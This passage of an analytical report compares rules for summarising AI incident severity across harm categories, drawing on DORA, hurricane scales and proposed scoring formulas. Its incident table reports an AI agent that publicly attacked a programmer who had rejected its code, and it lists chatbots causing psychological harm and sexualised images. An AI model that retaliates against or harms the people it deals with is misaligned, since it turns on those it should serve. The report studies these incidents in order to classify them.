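That conclusion depends on the order of the groups, meaning whose harm matters most, and they say their order is only an illustration. When they swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, the ranking of categories hardly changed, but larger changes to the order can alter it. They also calculated the lowest and highest score that each category could get under any order. Political harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 and financial harms from 0.35 to 0.67, so political harms would rank below financial harms under the order that gives political harms their lowest score.

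The score also doesn't measure how badly anyone suffered. A worker's death counts as rank 5, while a minor falsehood that reaches the general public counts as rank 9. The researchers suggest that others could use the MIT tracker's levels instead of groups. The calculation would then include actual severity, and each category's score would be its average level on a different scale.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

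Gomez and colleagues did something that the other projects had not, which was to design a rule and then run real incidents through it to see what it missed. The rule decides which incidents need an international response. It has eight criteria, which an assessor goes through in order:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The incident is within scope. The framework excludes nothing itself but follows existing legal exclusions, such as those for military systems.
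3. The AI helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control of the system. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has suffered harm.
4. The incident shares a root cause with others in a set period. If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. A recognised kind of harm has occurred, and it has reached Level 4 or 5.
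6. Containing the incident requires countries to work together.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. The incident was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

Cases reach "Escalate" mainly by meeting the third criterion or by causing a Level 4 harm that spreads across borders. "Alert" is for lesser cases that still point to a wider risk, such as a near miss, and "Discard" is for the rest. The third criterion follows a World Health Organization rule that countries must report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few people have caught them. INES, by contrast, rates near misses no higher than Level 3.

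| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers found a database of AI agents' access tokens open to anyone | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
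| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence paid for AI-written fake news | Escalate |
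| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The images and the psychological harm were the hardest cases. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, some of them of children. For chatbots, the researchers cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate counts everyone who shows these signs, whether or not ChatGPT caused them, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the chatbot did. There were also reports of users who were hospitalized or died.

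By the scale's written descriptions, both cases reached Level 3 in several categories and Level 4 in none. The framework has no way to add harms across categories, so neither case should have counted as severe.

Yet the final decision in both cases was "Escalate". Gomez and colleagues explain that the fourth criterion let them assess the incidents as a group. A single image might be Level 2 or 3, they write, but millions of them together reach Level 4 or 5. This seems to conflict with their finding that no category reached Level 4. Most likely, they judged the combined harm to be severe because of its scale, even though it matched no written description of Level 4. If so, someone who followed the descriptions literally, instead of using judgement as the assessors did, would have failed to escalate either case.

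The test also provides weaker evidence than the phrase "systematic under-detection" in the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested their own framework on ten cases that they had picked to cover particular kinds of risk, so the results can show that a type of failure exists, but not how common it is. They also decided themselves which results were correct, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. This is quite likely, since the two reviewers in the MIT pilot agreed only moderately better than chance on severity.

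### Why the two cases stopped at Level 3

Three different faults could keep a serious harm at Level 3, and only one of them lies in the aggregation rule.

The most obvious fault is that the scale lacks descriptions for some harms. Gomez and colleagues say that distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't fit any existing description. The scale from the MIT survey, for example, has no column for psychological harm, so a suicide counts only as a physical harm, and fewer than 100 deaths is Level 3. For toxic content, Level 4 requires "large-scale coordinated attacks" or mass radicalisation, but Grok's users acted separately. Better descriptions could raise both cases to Level 4 without changing the highest-criterion rule. The tracker's new categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation could help, depending on their thresholds.

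Another fault is to rate each occurrence separately. If an assessor rates one image at a time, millions of images produce millions of low ratings and no high one. SB 53 sets its thresholds for "a single incident", which encourages this. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance (DORA) instead require firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. This kind of addition stays within one dimension, as when INES adds up isotopes from one release, so assessors don't need to decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another.

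Grouping works for the images, which came from one feature of one product. It is harder for psychological harm from chatbots, which has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. The harm is always present in many countries, so a rule triggered by its presence would produce an alert either permanently or never. They prefer a rule triggered by unusual increases.

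The aggregation rule is at fault only if the scale describes every harm, the assessor has grouped the repeated ones, and several Level 3 harms together are still worse than Level 3. With levels this wide, that happens only in a narrow range of cases. Three financial losses of $20 million are each Level 3, and so is their total of $60 million. The total reaches Level 4 only if the three losses average more than about $33 million. The logarithmic bound on what is missed by using only the highest level is also half as large as it is for tenfold levels.

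An assessor may also record one harm as several 3s. A sexualised image of a real woman is toxic content, invades her privacy and violates her rights, and if most victims are women, it may also count as differential treatment. Adding four 3s for that image would make the case look worse only because the scale has four columns for it. In the chatbot case, by contrast, one person's death and another's breakdown are separate harms.

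Gomez and colleagues did not test the three faults separately. The variations they describe changed facts such as the number of countries affected, the data available from developers, and whether the victims were especially vulnerable. To find out how much the aggregation rule matters, researchers would have to rate the same grouped incidents, with complete descriptions, and change only the rule.

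## How should AI harms be summarised?

The easiest way to see the effect of an aggregation rule is to apply different rules to the same incidents. Suppose officials rate four invented AI incidents from 0 (no harm) to 5 in each of five categories: physical harm, financial loss, privacy, rights and psychological harm.

In incident A, a faulty medicine-dosing system kills hundreds of people and does no other recorded harm. Incident C involves the same fault, caught much sooner. In incident B, a system that decides who gets welfare benefits does substantial harm of all five kinds. Incident D is a smaller version of B.

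| Rule | A (4,0,0,0,0) | B (3,3,3,3,3) | C (3,0,0,0,0) | D (2,2,2,2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of the levels | 4 | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| Level of the total harm, if each level is ten times the one below | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Escalate on one 4 or three 3s | yes | yes | no | no |
| Highest level plus half the other levels, adding at most 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
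| Highest level, plus one if several categories tie there at 3 or above | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A and B are each at least as bad as C in every category, and B is at least as bad as D in every category, so no rule in the table ranks C above A or B, or D above B. The rules disagree only about how A compares with B, A with D, and C with D.

Adding the levels is the easiest of the six rules to reject. It puts D above A, by 10 to 4, although A killed hundreds of people. That order is right only if each level is less than about 2.2 times as bad as the one below. B should outrank A, and D should outrank C, only if that factor is below 5. On the scale Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of AI experts, most financial thresholds are 100 times the one below, so five equal harms together are only about a third of a level above one of them.

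The third rule adds up the harms themselves, which is what most people want from a total. But it needs a common unit for deaths, privacy losses and rights violations, and people haven't agreed on one. For now, it is mainly useful for checking simpler rules.

### Counting thresholds

Financial firms in the EU already work under a counting rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to report major computer incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must have affected critical services, which include any service that requires authorisation. It must also meet at least two of six thresholds:

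- **Clients and transactions:** for example, more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of normal daily transactions.
- **Reputation:** media coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely breach of regulatory requirements or loss of important business.
- **Duration:** more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical service.
- **Geography:** an impact in two or more EU countries.
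- **Data:** a loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** more than €100,000.

A malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss counts as major without meeting a second threshold, because its effects can be serious long before anyone discovers them.

DORA uses different rules at different steps. Firms add up costs such as stolen funds, overtime and compensation to get one figure. The thresholds for clients and reputation are each met if any one of their conditions holds. Firms then count how many thresholds the incident meets. All but the smallest firms must also check every month for repeated incidents. Two or more incidents within six months count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause and would together qualify as major.

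The European Commission says it combines criteria because they are linked. Combining them is sensible when each threshold is low, since a single newspaper article would otherwise make an incident major. But linked criteria also make double counting likely. If a bank's payment system is down for three hours and a newspaper reports it, the incident meets two thresholds, although the article is mostly a consequence of the downtime. A software fault that costs a bank €50 million in half an hour meets only one threshold if no client is affected and nobody outside the bank hears of it.

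The rule classes many mild incidents as major. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), and the EU's financial supervisors said that the direct impact on clients and transactions was generally limited. This may be acceptable for supervisors who want early warning, but the public can learn little from DORA's "major" label about how much harm an incident did.

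DORA's rule would misclassify the invented incidents if it were copied directly. If an incident had to reach level 3 in two categories, B would count but A would not, even though A caused hundreds of deaths. An AI rule therefore needs to let an incident count for one grave harm alone.

Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on major incident reporting under the PSD2* (2017), an incident at a payment firm was major if it met one criterion at a higher impact level or three at a lower one. This is almost the same as "one 4 or three 3s". A&O Shearman's *EBA repeals guidelines on major incident reporting* (2025) explains that the authority repealed the guidelines in January 2025 because DORA had introduced a common reporting system, so the repeal is not evidence that the rule worked badly.

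Escalating an incident because it has three 3s is easier to justify by uncertainty in the ratings than by adding up harm. Adding up treats three harms at one level as equal to one at the next, which fits levels that rise threefold but not tenfold or a hundredfold. To see the effect of uncertainty, suppose one in ten harms rated 3 should have been rated 4, and the errors are independent. The chance that an incident includes at least one such harm is then 10% with a single 3, 27% with three and 41% with five. In practice the same person or language model often rates every category, so the errors are probably related and the chances for incidents with several 3s are lower. Still, an incident with several 3s deserves a second look more than an incident with one.

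Double counting would be a serious problem when combining AI harms, because one sexualised image can fall into four categories of harm. Assessors could reduce double counting by including a category only if its harm would remain without the others. A privacy breach and a resulting theft of money would count as two harms, but one humiliating image would not count as three just because three descriptions fit it.

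### Starting from the worst harm

In *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification with Diminishing-Contribution Context Modeling*, Singh proposes a formula for scoring the severity of AI security incidents. Each kind of harm has a weight. The highest weight among the harms present is the base score, and the other harms add half their combined weight, up to a fixed maximum. Singh limits their contribution to stop a collection of minor harms from scoring as high as one severe harm.

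The fifth row of the table adapts this idea by using levels as weights and setting the maximum at 0.9. B then scores 3.9, just below A. With a maximum of 1.5, B would score 4.5 and outrank A, and D would outrank C. The formula therefore works as intended only if the maximum is smaller than the gap between a severe harm and the next one down.

A low maximum can give very different incidents the same score. In the adapted rule, one extra harm at level 2 is enough to reach the maximum, so (3,2,0,0,0) scores 3.9, the same as B with its five 3s. If each level instead counts as ten times the harm of the level below and the harms are added, the two incidents score 3.0 and 3.7. Five equal harms then never score more than 0.7 of a level above one of them alone. Where the harms can be measured in a common unit, adding them also limits how much extra harms raise the score, without an arbitrary maximum.

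The rest of Singh's formula adds points to the score for the way the attack happened, with each further factor counting half as much as the one before. It then multiplies the result by the larger of two factors, one for the number of people affected and one for how far the damage spread. Using only the larger factor makes sense because an incident that spreads widely usually affects many people too.

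The last adjustment is more doubtful. It can lower the score when the evidence is weak or an investigation is unfinished, but can never raise it. A serious incident would get a low severity score on its first day, when a fast response matters most. Singh partly guards against this by requiring a person to review the case when confidence is low. Publishing severity and confidence separately would be clearer, for example "level 4, weak evidence".

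Singh published the formula to prevent anyone from patenting the method, so it is a proposal with no record of use. Meteorologists have developed a similar rule for hurricanes in more detail. The usual hurricane category depends only on wind, although storm surges and rain kill far more people in the United States. *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* (Bloemendaal et al., 2021) rates wind, surge and rain separately from 0 to 5. The overall category is at least the highest of the three ratings, and goes up by one if two hazards tie at 3 or above while the third is lower. Category 6 is for storms with several extreme hazards.

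Bloemendaal et al. rejected simple addition for the same reason it fails on A and D. A storm with three 2s would total 6 and rank above a storm with a single 5, which would total 5.

Their rule, extended to five categories in the last row of the table, gives both A and B a 4. It treats two 3s as equal to one 4, which is right if each level is twice as bad as the one below. For AI levels that rise much faster than that, adding a level would overstate the harm. The hurricane data can't show whether adding a level is a good idea even for storms. The new scale puts 16 of the 20 costliest US storms from 1996 to 2018 at Category 3 or above, but most of the improvement over the wind scale comes from including surge and rain at all.

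### One level, a profile or both

The best argument for a single public level is that people will make one anyway. When France moved to four indices, the official in charge still wanted one number for the press, and the MIT tracker's website lets users sort incidents by their highest level. If there will be a summary anyway, officials should choose the rule for producing it openly, explain it and apply it to every incident in the same way.

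One objection to a single severity level is that it treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm, although there is no agreed calibration for AI harms. People also treat levels as cut-offs. Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, cite an earlier survey about Hurricane Sally in which several residents said they usually evacuate only for Category 3 and above. Sally was a Category 2 storm, and its extreme rain surprised many of them.

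Publishing the profile alone avoids the unsupported comparison and, like the French indices, lets readers apply their own priorities. If experts later change their minds about how the categories compare, an overall level would have to be recalculated, but the profile would remain useful.

But readers can't tell from a long profile whether to be alarmed. Many pairs of incidents also have no clear order, and this problem is worse with 13 categories than with France's four. Headline writers will still pick one number from the list, perhaps the most alarming or the most convenient.

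The third option is to publish the highest level together with the dimension that determined it and the full profile. An announcement about an incident like A might read, "This incident is level 4 because of physical harm. Privacy harm is level 2, harm to rights has not yet been assessed, and no other harm has been reported." Readers can quickly see the overall level, which kind of harm determined it, and what has not been assessed.

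Some evidence supports this format. Mol and colleagues showed 4,000 residents of US coastal states warnings about ten invented storms. One randomly chosen group saw only the wind category. The other saw an overall category on the new scale and separate categories for wind, surge and rain. Both groups also saw the forecast wind speed, surge height and rainfall. People who saw the separate categories named the main hazard correctly for 3.7 storms on average, compared with 1.3 in the other group.

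Even 3.7 out of ten is a poor result, though the marking was strict, accepting only one answer when two hazards were equally severe. The experiment also changed the overall category at the same time as it added the separate ones, and no group saw a profile without an overall level. It therefore supports giving people more than a wind category, but can't show how much of the benefit came from the profile.

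The effect on people's plans was mixed. The intention to evacuate rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, where the new category was at least two higher than the old one, but fell from 3.1 to 2.7 where the two categories were equal. Mol and colleagues suggest that people find a surge of eight feet less frightening once it is labelled Category 2. Describing an AI incident as "privacy 2" could reassure people in the same way, whether or not the rating is reliable.

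The main objection to the third option, publishing all the levels, is that extra numbers can look more reliable than they are. Two careful human reviewers in the MIT pilot agreed only moderately better than chance, and publishing all the levels doesn't make any of them more accurate. Newspapers could also still print only the first one. Even so, the format is better than a single level on its own, because a reader who doubts the rating can see which category to question.

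### What is different about AI

Many AI harms are small for each person but affect large numbers of people. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* warns that its scale rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many of them, such as lost jobs. No rule for combining categories can correct this, because the harm is already missing from the profile. Assessors have to group the cases first, as with the Grok images.

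The threshold also has to suit very large services. DORA's absolute threshold of 100,000 clients exists mainly for large firms. OpenAI estimates that 500,000 of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That number would exceed the absolute threshold, but it is 0.07% of all users, which would be far below the 10% threshold.

Gomez and colleagues suggest treating harm that is always present the way banks treat fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for AI, regulators would have to agree on categories, then require continuous measurement, then set tolerances. At present, developers measure different things. OpenAI's count of users with signs of mental illness, for example, can't be added to Anthropic's finding that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations could severely disempower users.

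Tolerances can miss existing harm. If a chatbot was already harming many people when measurement began, that harm becomes the baseline, and an alarm that responds to increases won't go off. Regulators would therefore need an absolute limit as well. It would also help if incident records showed slow harms clearly. In *Cryptographic Hash-Based Incident Deduplication with Architecturally-Separated Acute and Chronic Harm Classification*, Singh proposes tracking sudden and long-term harm separately within the record of one incident, because they come to light at different speeds and need different evidence.

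Violations of rights pose another difficulty because they have no natural unit. Officials can count people wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error, but a count gives the same weight to an hour in a police station as to a year in prison. Putting a price on each case would make it possible to add them up, but few people would accept the total as a measure of how serious the violations were.

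DORA has a similar problem with damage to reputation, and solves it with yes-or-no questions. A rights category could use questions such as these:

- Did anyone lose their liberty, home, job or income?
- Has a court or regulator found a violation?
- Is it impossible to reverse the decision or repair its effects?
- Did the system single out people because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity?

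Two people are more likely to agree on these answers than on whether a violation was "substantial" or "severe". However, the answers don't capture differences in degree, and the questions are biased towards violations that have already reached a court.

Finally, there is no agreed way to match severity levels across categories of harm. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that giving levels to deaths, lost dignity and damage to democracy involves value judgements, and that thresholds suit harms that are easy to count. A committee could decide which harms belong at the same level, as the designers of INES did, but INES covers harms from a single source, radiation, while an AI committee would have to compare a fatal accident with a rigged election.

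Until someone does this, assessors can check whether a decision depends on the calibration. If physical harm is a level too high, A drops from 4 to 3 and no longer meets the rule of one 4 or three 3s. B would still meet the rule even if two categories were a level too high, because at least three 3s would remain. D stays below the threshold unless at least three categories are too low. In these examples, the three-3s condition is less sensitive to a single calibration error than the one-4 condition.

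### A rule for each use

The following recommendations are based on how the rules behave and on experience with storms and banks, not on research findings. Nobody has compared these rules on real AI incidents.

When officials describe an incident to the public, they should give its highest level and name the category. They can defend "level 4 for physical harm" today, but "a level 4 incident" assumes that levels are calibrated across categories, which they aren't. If several categories tie for the highest level, the announcement should name all of them, so that nobody mistakes B for C. The extra step from the hurricane scale is not worth adding, because officials would have to explain why an incident with nothing above level 3 is rated level 4.

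A rule for urgent response should err toward action, so a good starting point is to escalate any case with one harm rated 4 or three rated 3. A few events, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, should trigger a response before anyone has rated the harm, as malicious intrusions do under DORA. Weak evidence should send a case to human review but should not lower its severity. The rule does not need a decimal score, which people often misused in CVSS, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*. If the team has more escalated cases than it can handle, it can start with those with the highest single level and use the next-highest to break ties.

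A legal duty should depend on written thresholds that a company can check against its own records. One severe harm should be enough to trigger the duty, and so should several lesser ones. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither of the numerical thresholds in California's SB 53, which has no lower tier. A second tier at, for example, ten casualties and $100 million would cover it, provided that meeting two lower thresholds was enough. The law should also require companies to combine incidents with the same cause. Otherwise, a million small harms could go unreported because each is below the thresholds. A weighted sum would be less suitable because a company could dispute every weight in court. Companies would still have a reason to argue that an incident fell just short of a threshold, but that dispute would be about facts.

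Statistics should keep the profiles and, where possible, the amounts behind them. Researchers can then report how many incidents reached each level in each category, and recalculate the series when a threshold changes. They should not add up the category counts to get a total number of incidents, because one incident can appear in several categories. They should not average levels either. If officials publish a total of "major" incidents, they should also publish the reasons incidents qualified, as the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) does with a chart of the criteria that triggered the reports. Otherwise, a rise in incidents that qualified through media coverage would look the same as a rise in incidents that cost people their savings.
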